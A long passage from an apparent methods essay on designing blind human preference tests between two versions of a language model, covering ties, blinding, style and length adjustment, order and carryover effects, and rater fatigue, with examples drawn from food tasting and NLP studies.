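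So the control pairs neither strengthen nor refute the claim of a training gain. But the developer can't cite the 80% of judgments that reported a difference as evidence that the models differ, because raters also reported a difference in 76% of judgments when both responses came from the same model.

### Swapped choices

People who state preferences so freely may not really hold them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this using choice blindness, a method in which the experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice and checks whether they notice. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each. After half of the pairs, Wu showed participants the response they had chosen and asked for their reasons. In four of these cases per person, Wu instead showed the rejected response under a heading that called it their choice.

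Participants didn't object in 91% of the 200 trials where the response they had picked was swapped for another. Language models, with manual checks, sorted their written reasons by which response they fitted. The reasons matched the original pick in 34.5% of the 200 trials and the substitute in 21%. In another 35.5%, they were too vague to place ("Good response. I like it").

Wu concludes that the setting partly constructs people's preferences, and that the human feedback used to train models is less reliable than developers assume. The swaps are weak evidence for that. Each one came after the participant had chosen, whereas in a real preference test the developer records the first click unaltered, so the 91% is not an error rate for judgments. The second page showed only one response, with no letter to identify it. Participants could have chosen carefully and then forgotten the wording,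 trusted the page, or noticed the mistake and not reported it. The 34.5% whose reasons still fitted their original choice suggest that at least some of them remembered it.

More worryingly, Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing preference labels only 56.1% of the time, when random choices would agree 50% of the time. Many of these pairs may have been too close to call, but participants had to pick a winner. A better test of the original choices would show people the same pair again some time later, which Wu names as future work.

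The study casts doubt on the reasons people give. One participant praised a swapped response as "specific and accurate" although it described Lucifer as a planet. A developer who asks raters why they preferred the new model may get fluent explanations for choices that had other causes, so the explanations shouldn't count as extra evidence for the gain.

### What to do with the 250 ties

The market researchers Michael Baumgardner and Ron Tatham, writing in Quirk's, compare the usual ways of handling no-preference answers: dropping them, splitting them evenly or dividing them in proportion to the stated preferences. In the running example, whether the result is significant depends on which method is used.

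| Treatment of the 250 ties | New model's share | Test statistic (1.96 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 53.0% | 1.90 |
| Split evenly, count as 250 real votes | 52.4% | 1.70 |
| Split evenly, with the correct variance | 52.4% | 1.90 |
| Split in proportion, count as real votes | 53.0% | 2.12 |

The last row is wrong because it leaves the share at 53% but counts 1,250 people as having stated a preference, and the invented votes push the result over the threshold. Baumgardner and Tatham call this method especially dangerous. They recommend treating the data as three outcomes, which in practice gives almost the same result as dropping the ties.

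Splitting ties evenly between the two models does not weaken the test if the analyst calculates the variance correctly. Half-votes pull the share towards 50%, but they also vary less than whole votes, and the two effects cancel in the test. *Command A* reports its win rates with ties split this way. Developers should say which share they are quoting, since 53.0% without ties and 52.4% with ties split describe the same data. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, finds that half-votes shrink the margins between models on Chatbot Arena and so raise the number of judgments needed. Part of that increase seems to come from using the same variance for half-votes as for whole ones.

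Statisticians can also model the ties. Roger Davidson extended the Bradley–Terry formula in 1970 by adding a term for them:

probability that i beats j = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ + ν√(sᵢsⱼ)),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two strengths and ν sets how common ties are. In the example ν is about 0.50, and the ratio of strengths is still 530 to 470, exactly as if the ties had gone in the bin. The extra term is more useful in a ranking of many models.

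The two-alternative choice model comes from Thurstone's approach instead. Bojesen Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2012), in *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol*, show how to estimate it with ordinary statistical software. A rater forms an impression of each response and declares a tie if the two impressions differ by less than a threshold, τ. The probabilities are

prefers old = Φ((−τ − d′)/√2)

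no preference = Φ((τ − d′)/√2) − Φ((−τ − d′)/√2),

and the rest prefer the new model. The example gives a τ of about 0.36 and a d′ of about 0.09. That is slightly below the 0.11 that comes from treating 53% as a forced choice. Raters who state a preference have felt a difference larger than τ, and large differences point the right way a little more often than small ones.

Bi, Lee and O'Mahony (2015), in *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test*, fit this model to test pairs and control pairs together. The model also helps to interpret the gap between the 20% and 24% tie rates. A difference in average liking of d′ = 0.09 would lower the tie rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to explain the gap. If the gap were real, it would more likely be because raters noticed a change and disagreed about its value. A gap of that size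 would be statistically significant with 1,250 control pairs instead of 200.

Both models assume that ties are most common between closely matched products. The evidence that this holds for language models is mixed. Lee finds a median tie rate of 11.4% across frequently compared pairs on Chatbot Arena, but 21.1% where the preference margin was 10 points or less. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30–40% of votes in three Arena datasets were ties, and finds almost no link with how close the models' ratings were. Ties in those datasets were about a third more likely on very easy prompts and on highly objective ones, where both models presumably got the answer right. Arena's visitors can also reject both answers, and the two studies may differ in whether they count those votes as ties. A developer who adds easy prompts will probably get more ties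 even if the models haven't changed, which is another reason to take control pairs from the same prompts.

### Forcing a choice

A developer could avoid these problems by removing the tie button. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2025) allows either a forced choice or a no-preference option.

The argument for forcing a choice is that people often have a slight preference that they don't think is worth reporting. People also differ in how readily they say they have no preference, as the Japanese and American juice drinkers and the older and younger HUMAINE participants did, and a forced choice keeps this from affecting whose opinions count. Experiments with AI judges offer some support. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a language model that scored responses one at a time gave equal scores in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When it had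 to compare the two responses directly, only 3.9% were ties. On pairs where the responses really differed but had received equal scores, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. But those equal scores came from a coarse scale with about 20 values, much like Kim's six-point scale, and a person who presses "no preference" has already compared the two responses.

The argument against forcing a verdict is that some ties are correct. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), also about AI judges, separates pairs on which people agree about the better response from pairs on which they don't. A judge that declares a tie on the first kind has missed a difference, but a tie on the second kind is accurate. Forcing a verdict on the second kind only adds guesses, which pull the preference share towards 50%. These guesses can distort the share more if people favour one side of the screen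 when guessing.

Forcing raters to choose may not make the test more sensitive. If raters follow the threshold model, those 250 ties are the judgments where they felt the least difference, so their forced choices would be the closest to coin flips. Forcing them would give an expected share of about 52.5%, and the developer would need roughly 17% more judgments for the same power. The advantage of allowing ties disappears if raters press the tie button to avoid reading.

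A single no-preference option is usually better for testing a training gain, because the developer also needs to know how many people wouldn't care about the change. The developer can still recover slight leanings by asking raters who choose that option which response they would pick if they had to. Raters who state a preference should get a follow-up question too, perhaps about how strong the preference is. Otherwise people will soon learn that a tie means extra work and stop choosing it.

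## What must be hidden from raters, and what can still give a model away?

Knowing which of two responses comes from the newer model can easily sway a rater who has no strong preference between them. Ralph Allison and Kenneth Uhl demonstrated this kind of effect with beer in 1964. They gave a few hundred drinkers brown bottles of five well-known brands to drink and rate at home. For the blind part of the test, the researchers soaked off the labels and wire-brushed the caps. Drinkers rated their favourite brand higher when the bottles were labelled but, according to the magazine Money (2014), showed almost no preference for any brand when they were not.

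Uhl and Mauser (1979) repeated the test under stricter conditions in *Allison and Uhl Revisited* and got a different result. They gave 240 students six pairs of beers each, three with labels and three without, drawn from nine brands. Labels changed which beers the students called stronger, lighter or more filling, but had no significant effect on which they preferred. The threshold was a strict 1%, though, and in one of the two analyses the effect on preference would have been significant at the usual 5%. Uhl and Mauser point out that the brands in the 1964 test were much more alike. Labels probably affect preference more when the products are similar, and two versions of one language model can be very similar.

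People are also poor at predicting what they would choose without the label. *Consumer Misinformation and the Brand Premium* describes an in-store blind taste test in which shoppers expected to seldom pick the shop's own brand, but an overwhelming majority picked it. A rater's assurance that names make no difference is therefore weak evidence.

It also matters when people learn the identity. Live Science's *Good Beer Not Just a Matter of Taste* describes an experiment in which 388 pub patrons tried a beer containing balsamic vinegar. Some knew about the vinegar before tasting, some found out afterwards and some never knew. According to the Association for Psychological Science, only those who knew beforehand differed significantly from the others in how much they liked the beer. Telling raters the models' names after a vote should therefore not affect that vote, but they will still have that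 knowledge when they judge the next pair.

### Labels on text

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) did much the same with prose. They had GPT-4 write its own version of each of 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident in many styles. They then asked 556 participants which of two passages better matched a given style.

| What participants saw | How often they chose GPT-4's passage |
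|---|---|
| No authors | 55.3% |
| Correct authors | 47.8% |
| Authors swapped | 61.5% |

Swapping the labels on the same passages moved the result by 13.7 points, more than four times the 3-point margin in the running example. Queneau's reputation may have caused part of the shift, because the human label named him. When language models judged the same passages, the shift was 34.3 points, so a developer who uses AI judges has to hide the names from them too.

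Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, used the names of successive models, which is closer to a test of a training gain. Each of 162 people worked with one model after reading a page that either described it correctly or presented it as a stronger or weaker model. Before starting, those who expected a stronger model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, and the description had no significant effect on it.

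Morabito and colleagues conclude that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure raters' expectations at least as much as the models. That conclusion is too strong for Arena, because the study's participants saw a name and rated a single model, while Arena's visitors choose between two anonymous ones.

Some experiments have found little or no effect. In *Know Your Author* (2026), short stories scored 4.72 on average with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with none. The differences were not significant, although a study of about 250 readers could miss a modest effect. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) divided 500 people between human and AI labels and found a small effect on one rating and none on the others. Developers cannot use these studies to predict how far the labels "new" and "old" would shift a particular test, but hiding those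 labels takes little effort.

### Who has to be blind

Raters are not the only people who can tilt the result.

- Raters should see no model names and no hint that one model is newer. Haverals and Martin kept any mention of AI out of the task for their blind group. The developer should also randomise which response appears on the left, and reveal the names only after a rater's last judgment.
- Whoever chooses the prompts should finish before seeing any responses. Otherwise they may favour prompts on which the new model happened to do well.
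- Whoever collects the responses needs one rule for errors and retries. Rerunning only the new model's failures would give it a second chance that the old model never had.
- Whoever excludes data should not know which model each judgment favoured. Morabito and colleagues reviewed every submission blind to condition, before analysing any outcomes, and replaced ten participants. A fixed rule is even safer. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), for instance, excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison.
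- The analyst should see the models only as X and Y. That is weak protection, because anyone can guess that the developer hopes the new model is the winner. The analyst should therefore also write down how to treat ties and style before seeing the counts.

In the running example, if the developer threw out just one careless rater who had preferred the old model four times, the test statistic would rise from 1.90 to 2.03 and the result would become significant.

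### What survives when the name is gone

Raters may try to identify the source. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants ranked comments with no stated source last by a wide margin, apparently because they wanted to know who had written them.

The easiest way to identify an anonymous model is to ask it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 64 private models from ten providers by asking anonymous models on Chatbot Arena who they were and who had trained them. The site discards votes in which a model reveals its identity. A developer with fixed prompts can do better by searching the responses for names before any rater sees them.

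Someone who writes their own prompts can also identify a model indirectly. Models mostly give the same answers to questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a fruit", but each has some unusual answers that it gives repeatedly. *Forty Questions* (2026) used forty such answers to identify a model from among 94, and was right 92.5% of the time.

Ordinary prose can also give a model away, at least to software. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, a classifier correctly identified which of five chat models wrote a response 97.1% of the time. Accuracy among four open models was 96.3%, and fell only to 93.0% when the researchers asked for a single short paragraph and 91.4% when they asked for plain text without lists or bold type. The first word or word fragment alone gave about 50% accuracy, because some models often begin with "Certainly!" and others with "Based on the text". Refusals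 probably give models away too, since a model tends to decline in stock phrases that its regular users have seen before. Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of one model, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

Speed can also give a model away, because many chatbots display words as they produce them and raters can see the faster model finish first. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that adjusts for loading time. A developer with fixed prompts can remove this clue by generating both responses beforehand and showing them complete.

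Style can unblind only raters who know which style belongs to which model, as regular users of the old model may well. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, an anonymous programmer built a public blind test of the two. According to VentureBeat, the programmer told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which". A slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. In Surge AI's test, where GPT-4o kept its emoji, GPT-4o came out slightly ahead. The two groups also differed in other ways, and people who post their results are not a random sample. Still, removing the formatting also removed part of what some users liked about GPT-4o.

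### Asking raters to guess

A blinding check measures how well raters can identify the newer model. After a rater gives their final preference, the developer explains that one of the two responses came from a newer version of the model and asks which one. Asking earlier would lead raters to look for clues in the remaining pairs.

Every pair contains one response from each model, so random guesses are right half the time. The baseline is less obvious when people judge texts one by one. The experts in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* correctly classified about 56% of transcripts, which the paper compares with a "chance" score of 67%. But two thirds of the transcripts involved an AI therapist, so someone would score 67% by answering "AI" every time and 50% by flipping a coin.

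Whether raters can identify who wrote a text in one test is a poor predictor of whether they can in another. Participants in *LLM or Human?* (2026) were moderately confident in their guesses about who had written research abstracts, but did no better than chance. Participants in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* identified therapists' answers at a rate well above chance.

Raters may also assume that the response they like better came from the newer model. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) similarly finds that people who love a piece of AI-generated art tend to think a human made it.

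Suppose 400 raters each compare one pair of responses and guess which came from the new model, and 212 of them (53%) prefer the new model's response. Nobody recognises either model, but three quarters of the raters guess that the response they preferred is the new model's. Then 206 of the 400 guesses (51.5%) will be right, which correctly suggests no leak. But among the raters who guessed wrong, only 27% preferred the new model. An analyst who kept only those raters, because they seemed to be the blind ones, would conclude that the new model had lost badly. The analyst should check for a leak using the overall share of correct guesses, and keep all the raters in.

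Now suppose 240 guesses, or 60%, are right. Even if every rater had guessed that the response they preferred came from the newer model, only 53% would have been right. Preference could explain the gap only if raters who preferred the new model were much more likely to call their favourite newer than raters who preferred the old one. More likely, some raters recognised the new model. If a fifth of them did and the others guessed at random, 60% of guesses would be right.

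The harm from a leak depends on how strongly raters react to knowing which model they are rating. In Haverals and Martin's study, labels moved participants' choices by 6 to 8 points from the blind result. If recognising a model had the same effect, a leak to a fifth of the raters would shift the preference share by about 1.4 points, nearly half the margin. The shift could favour either model, because some people are loyal to the old one. A developer can measure the reaction by showing correct labels to one random group of extra raters and swapped labels to another. If the preference share is about the same in both groups, the leak did little damage.

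### Length and formatting

Style can also change the preference share even when no rater recognises the models. Suppose the new model tends to write longer responses, and the 1,000 stated preferences break down as follows.

| Longer response | Pairs | Prefer new model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model's | 700 | 400 | 57.1% |
| Old model's | 300 | 130 | 43.3% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 530 | 53.0% |

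The longer response won about 57% of the time, whichever model wrote it. If each model had written the longer response equally often, the new model's share would have been the average of 57.1% and 43.3%, or 50.2%.

A regression does the same calculation for differences of any size:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·x.

Here p is the probability that a rater prefers the new model's response, and x is how much longer that response is than the old model's. The coefficient b is the effect of length, and a is the new model's advantage when the lengths are equal. Setting x to zero gives the length-adjusted preference share, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ). If x is 1 when the new response is longer and −1 when it is shorter, the table gives a = 0.01 and b = 0.28, and the adjusted share is again 50.2%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 54%, so the adjustment doesn't prove that length explains the whole gain.

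*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies this method to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses against those of a reference model. One version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be verbose. After the adjustment, these rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The adjusted ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes.

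Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added length, headings, lists and bold type to the Bradley–Terry formula for those human votes. In the 2024 data, length mattered far more than formatting, with a coefficient of about 0.25 per standard deviation of the length difference, compared with about 0.03 or less for each formatting feature. Between otherwise equal models, a response one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time. By that estimate, a new model whose responses were half a standard deviation longer on average would get a share of 53% from length alone. Users and models have changed since 2024, so a developer should estimate the effect from the test's own data.

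Analysts keep finding more features to adjust for. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emoji and five levels of sentiment, and Liu (2026) regressed 140,000 Arena votes on 11 features of the text. With so many features, a developer could try combinations until the margin became statistically significant, which is another reason to choose the features in advance.

### Should style count?

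*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* treats length as an undesirable mediator, meaning an unwanted step between cause and effect. Training makes responses longer, and longer responses win. The argument for removing length's effect is that padding can win votes without helping anyone. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short.

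Li and colleagues are less inclined to dismiss style. They accept that people care about how a model says something as well as what it says, and their method shows the two effects separately. A clear layout can save a reader time. A response may also be longer because it includes a step that the old model left out, and a regression that only counts words will attribute the benefit of that step to length. Arena admits a similar problem with its adjustment for sentiment, since cheerful answers may also be better ones. So an adjusted share isn't a reliable measure of quality apart from style.

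Which share to report depends on the claim. If the developer claims that users prefer the new model's responses, the unadjusted 53% is the right figure, because users will also get the length and formatting. If the claim is that training made the model more accurate, an adjusted share of 50.2% means that raters may have been rewarding length. Even a high adjusted share would not establish accuracy, so it would be better to check the facts or ask raters which response is more accurate.

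A developer may also want to know whether the training was worth its cost. To find out, the developer can have raters compare the new model with the old model when the old model is instructed to write at the new model's usual length. If raters prefer neither, users may still like the new model's responses better than those the old model writes without the instruction, but the developer could have had the same improvement by adding one sentence to the old model's prompt.

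## Does the order in which responses are shown change the result?

Raters who don't know the models' names still see one response before the other. Their verdicts may depend on that order, the pair they judged just before, how long they have been working, and which other questions they have to answer. These effects need different remedies, since swapping the two responses, for example, doesn't address tiredness.

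### First or second in the pair

Hunt (1993), in *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater*, analysed a taste test of ten chewing gums with 8,000 people in American shopping malls. Each person chewed one gum for 12 minutes, drank some mineral water, and got a second gum six minutes later. Every gum came first equally often, so without a position effect half of the people should have preferred the first gum they chewed, but 60.8% did. The figure was 58.2% among people who saw the brand and 63.4% among those who didn't, so blinding a test may strengthen the position effect. Order had less effect on some questions about specific qualities. About 54% called the first gum softer or sweeter, but 60% said its taste lasted longer.

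Other tests have found no position effect, or the opposite one. Hunt cites Penny and colleagues, who in 1972 reviewed 247 paired food tests. The first product led by at least two points in 24% of them and the second in 46%. Penny's team didn't report the sample sizes, so many of those leads may be due to chance. Hasegawa and colleagues found no clear position effect among their Japanese and American juice drinkers, possibly because of how they ran the experiment. They still recommend balancing the order.

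Part of the disagreement may come from how similar the products were. According to Hunt's review, Mitchell (1956) served pairs of whiskeys that ranged from identical to very different, and the bias towards the first glass grew as the whiskeys became more alike. Day (1969) found no position effect in 15 comparisons of foods chosen to differ widely. If text works the same way, position should matter a lot when people compare two versions of one model.

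The effect in food is a poor guide to the size of the effect in text, though, because part of it is probably physical. *The First Position Effect* (Brömlage, Strack and Volkmer, 2014) combined 80 consumer tests in which people rated samples one at a time. The first sample of a session scored a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the rest. The effect was as strong in experienced participants as in newcomers, and even trained panels showed a smaller version when they rated intensity. This fits the theory that the first sample dulls the palate, and reading a response has no such physical effect.

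### What an unbalanced test would have reported

Suppose the developer in the running example showed the new model's response first in half of the pairs, and the 1,000 stated preferences came out as follows.

| Order | Prefer new model | Prefer old model | New model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model first | 290 | 210 | 58% |
| New model second | 240 | 260 | 48% |
| Both orders | 530 | 470 | 53% |

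The order-balanced share is the average of the shares in the two orders:

(58% + 48%) / 2 = 53%.

The first-position share counts how often the first response won, whichever model wrote it. The new model won 290 times from first position and the old model 260 times, so it is

(290 + 260) / 1,000 = 55%.

The order of the responses therefore had a larger effect than the change in training. If order had no effect, a split this uneven between the first and second responses would occur less than 1% of the time, so the evidence for an order effect is also stronger than that for a training gain.

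If the new model had always come first, the developer would have expected to report a share of 58%, which is highly significant with 1,000 preferences. If it had always come second, the expected share would have been 48%, and the old model would have seemed slightly better. In general, when the new model comes first in a fraction f of the stated preferences, its expected share is

48% + f × 10 points.

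Even a small imbalance matters here. If the new model had come first 520 times instead of 500, its expected number of wins would have been 532, the number required for significance. Tossing a coin for each pair would put the new model first 520 or more times in about one test in nine. It is therefore better to fix the numbers in advance and show every prompt in both orders, each to different raters. If the orders end up unequal, the analyst can average the new model's win shares from the two orders instead of pooling the votes.

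Balancing the order removes the bias but doesn't correct for inattentive raters. The table is what one would expect if 10% of the stated preferences automatically went to the first response and the new model won 53.3% of the rest. Balancing splits those automatic choices equally between the two models, which pulls the new model's share slightly towards 50%.

### One response after the other

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) provides the closest evidence on chatbot answers. It compared text with speech, using 100 prompts, each with two responses, from PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and 21 language models. Half of the 106 participants, all in the US, read the responses, and half heard a speech program read them aloud. The researchers excluded the 12 who failed an attention check. The others judged up to 20 pairs each, which gave about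 nine ratings per response in each format. Participants got the two responses one after the other, in counterbalanced order. They rated each on a slider from 1 to 100 that didn't show the number, then chose a winner or declared a tie.

Listeners scored the second response 2.61 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 4.65. The estimate for readers is about 3.1 points, but the difference between the two groups is well within chance. When readers chose a winner, their ratings of the two responses typically differed by 34 points, compared with 20 for listeners. A shift of about 3 points would therefore leave most verdicts unchanged and change only the close ones, though a small preference margin may depend on those.

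Whether raters read or listened to the responses made a large difference. The average ratings of readers and listeners favoured the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is no better than chance. Inconsistency among individual raters explains some of this disagreement. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, a single reader scored 0.24 and a single listener 0.31, while the averages of about nine raters reached 0.74 and 0.81. Longer responses got higher ratings in both formats, but more so in text. A developer who wants to know whether a voice assistant has improved should therefore have raters listen to it.

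Broukhim and colleagues note that testers often show text side by side to reduce order effects. Readers can then go back and forth, although most will still read one response first. Their results don't show how large the order effect would be in that layout. Researchers can't estimate it from an AI judge's choices either, because Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths found in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* that many models' position biases differ from people's.

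### From one pair to the next

In food tests, carryover begins in the mouth. Sidel et al. explain in *Sharper methods of sensory analysis* that one stimulus can change how people perceive another, and that a receptor stops responding to a persistent stimulus. Under ASTM's *E2263-04* (2004), an earlier version of its standard for paired preference tests, tasters generally judge only one pair, to avoid bias. When tasters judged more than one pair in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs*, the order of identical and different pairs produced only occasional, slight contrast effects.

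People who judge text can also be influenced by their previous answer. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, analysed four sets of judgments by online workers, using expert or average judgments to account for what each item deserved. In two of the sets, workers chose between two answers and tended not to give the same one twice in a row. They judged whether one sentence followed from another in the first set, and which of two events happened first in the second. Having just given an answer lowered a worker's odds of giving it again by about 17% in the first task and 40% in the second, excluding workers who gave the same answer throughout. The workers may have felt that the other answer was due, as gamblers expect black after a run of reds.

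In the third set, workers scored translations from 0 to 100, and the carryover was in the opposite direction. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order. The fourth set, emotion ratings of news headlines, showed no significant effect once the researchers removed unreliable workers. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported a contrast effect, giving texts lower subjectivity scores after a run of very subjective ones.

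Earlier responses are less likely to skew a preference test than a scoring task. If a brilliant pair makes a rater harsher, the rater will be harsher on both responses in the next pair. A rater who avoids clicking "left" twice in a row will favour whichever model is on the right, which adds only noise if the positions are random. The more serious problem is that one pair can change what a rater looks for in the next. Someone who has just caught an invented quotation may start checking facts, which helps the more accurate model for the rest of the session.

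Mathur and colleagues recommend giving every rater a separate random order. Carryover then still affects individual judgments, but it no longer biases all judgments of the same pair in the same direction.

### A Williams design for four models

Showing responses in random order balances order effects only on average. *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (Williams, 1949) describes orders that balance them exactly, and *Designs to Balance the Effect of Order of Presentation* (MacFie, Bratchell and colleagues, 1989) applies these orders to consumer tests.

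Suppose raters score one response from each of four models, A, B, C and D, one at a time. The first order is A, B, D, C. Each later order moves every letter in the previous order one step along the alphabet, with D becoming A.

| Rater | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each model appears once in every position and comes immediately after each other model once. A simple rotation (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) balances only the positions, since B comes immediately after A three times and A never comes immediately after B. With more than four raters, the developer repeats the four rows. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* explains that an odd number of products needs two such squares, so five models would need ten rows.

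The design balances only the influence of the response immediately before. For instance, C never comes two places after A. Williams also gave larger designs that balance every earlier position, which take 12 rows for four models. The design also doesn't balance carryover within one person's session, which Nonyane and Theobald (2007) set out to do in *Design sequences for sensory studies*. Dropouts can upset the balance too, because it depends on complete sets of raters. Hasted, Buck and Wakeling (2001), in *Cyclic presentation order designs for consumer research*, offer alternatives for odd numbers of products that work better when turnout varies.

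The plain averages can still be slightly wrong. No model follows itself, so the best model always follows a weaker one. If raters judge each response by contrast with the previous one, the best model will look a little better than it is. Williams intended analysts to estimate such carryover and adjust for it.

A test that shows pairs of responses from only an old and a new model can use the same table if each letter stands for a kind of pair. A could be a pair with the new model's response first, B a pair with the old model's response first, C a control pair of two old responses, and D a control pair of two new ones. Half of all judgments would then be of control pairs, which is more than most developers will want to pay for.

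### What replaces a glass of water?

Tasters rinse their mouths and wait between samples so that one doesn't alter the taste of the next. Raters have no equivalent way to clear the first response from memory before reading the second. Waiting may even make the comparison worse when responses appear one after the other, because the rater will have forgotten more of the first by the time the second arrives.

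A developer can instead make the rater's memory of one pair less relevant to the next, mainly by separating similar prompts. If a question about mortgages follows one about a poem, little of what the rater noticed in the first pair will apply to the second. Raters should also be able to reread both responses before they answer.

The first few judgments need separate care. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, point out that a judge who scores items in sequence doesn't know at first how good the rest will be. This matters less when choosing between two responses than when scoring them, but raters still have to learn what a typical difference looks like before they can decide when to declare a tie. Food testers sometimes serve a dummy sample first and ignore the result. In one of Mitchell's whiskey experiments, tasters who got an extra whiskey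 beforehand showed no position effect, while those who didn't favoured the first glass. The equivalent for text would be two or three practice pairs, which should differ between raters so that one memorable pair doesn't set the standard for everyone.

### Earlier turns in a conversation

Separating prompts doesn't help when raters judge a conversation, because each turn is supposed to depend on the previous ones. Two common designs handle this dependence differently.

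In the first, as in HUMAINE, both models receive the same user messages, and each continues from its own earlier replies. But the user reads two replies and can write only one follow-up, which may suit one model better. If one reply is a question about where the user lives and the other is based on a guess, the follow-up "Leeds" answers the first but may not make sense after the second. The final verdict therefore covers two whole conversations, including any early advantage one model gained.

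In the second, one model has written the earlier turns. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that lets people talk to a model of their choice and occasionally asks them to compare two replies. One reply comes from the model they have been using, which the report calls the in-flow model, and the other from a model new to the conversation. The application hides which model wrote which reply. After the vote, the conversation continues from the winning reply, or from the in-flow model's reply if there is a tie.

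Both replies then answer the same history, which makes it easier to compare single replies cleanly. But the in-flow model wrote part of that history. Its reply may win because it fits the plan or tone the model set earlier, or lose because the user is tired of that tone. The other model may also imitate the in-flow model's style, as *Contagious Fingerprints* found, which would make the two replies seem more alike than the models are.

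Scale AI therefore adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. In outline, the formula becomes

log(p / (1 − p)) = (left model's strength − right model's strength) + a + b·x,

where p is the probability that the left reply wins, and strengths are on a logarithmic scale. The constant a is the advantage of being on the left. The variable x is 1 if the left model is in-flow and −1 if the right one is, so b is the advantage of having written the earlier turns.

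The correction works only if each model wrote the earlier turns in some of the conversations. A developer who tests a new model on the old model's current users could easily break that condition. If writing the earlier turns adds 2 percentage points to a model's win rate, a new model that would otherwise win 53% of comparisons would win 51%. The developer couldn't calculate the size of this advantage from the results, because the old model would have it in every comparison. The developer can avoid this by having each model write the opening turns in half of the conversations. Even then, the estimated advantage b is an average, and the advantage may be larger after twenty turns than after two.

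### Tired or practised

Ratings of food can fall as a session goes on. In an experiment by Kamen and colleagues (1970), mentioned in Hunt's review, people tried 4 to 12 samples and gave consistently lower ratings in the second half.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found a similar decline with text. They analysed the work of 908 Americans who each labelled up to 50 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Participants were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Beck and colleagues suspect that tiredness or boredom caused the decline. However, everyone who worked on the same 50 tweets saw them in the same order, so the study can't separate fatigue from the influence of earlier tweets.

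Practice can also improve judgments. Mathur and colleagues had workers score a series of 100 translations. Among the reliable workers, the previous score influenced the next one about two thirds less in the last third of the series than in the first.

The participants in *Same Words, Different Judgments* got faster without their ratings drifting. Over 20 trials, readers took about 16% less time for every six trials or so, and listeners about 9% less. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that people became more efficient, not less careful, and that sessions of up to an hour are workable. The evidence for that is thin, because the only attention check came at the start and readers' sessions averaged only 27 minutes. An average rating can also stay the same while raters stop telling good responses from bad ones. Some raters do seem to do so, since 10 of 22 barely varied their scores in a follow-up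 experiment where people heard the whole conversation in one voice.

Guessing late in a session would shrink the measured margin between the models, whereas raters becoming less generous overall would affect both models and leave the preference share unchanged. If the new model has a margin of 4 points among attentive judgments and a quarter of all judgments are guesses, the overall margin is 3 points. To detect guessing, the developer can put a few pairs with one obviously worse response near the start and end of the session. If raters do worse on the later pairs, the session is too long. Each prompt should also appear early for some raters and late for others, or the prompts that always come last will get the least careful judgments.

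### Preference first, details later

Developers often ask raters about accuracy, tone or helpfulness as well as which response they prefer overall. Asking these questions first can change the overall preference. A rater who has just scored two responses for accuracy will probably give accuracy more weight when choosing between them, which helps the new model if it is the more accurate one.

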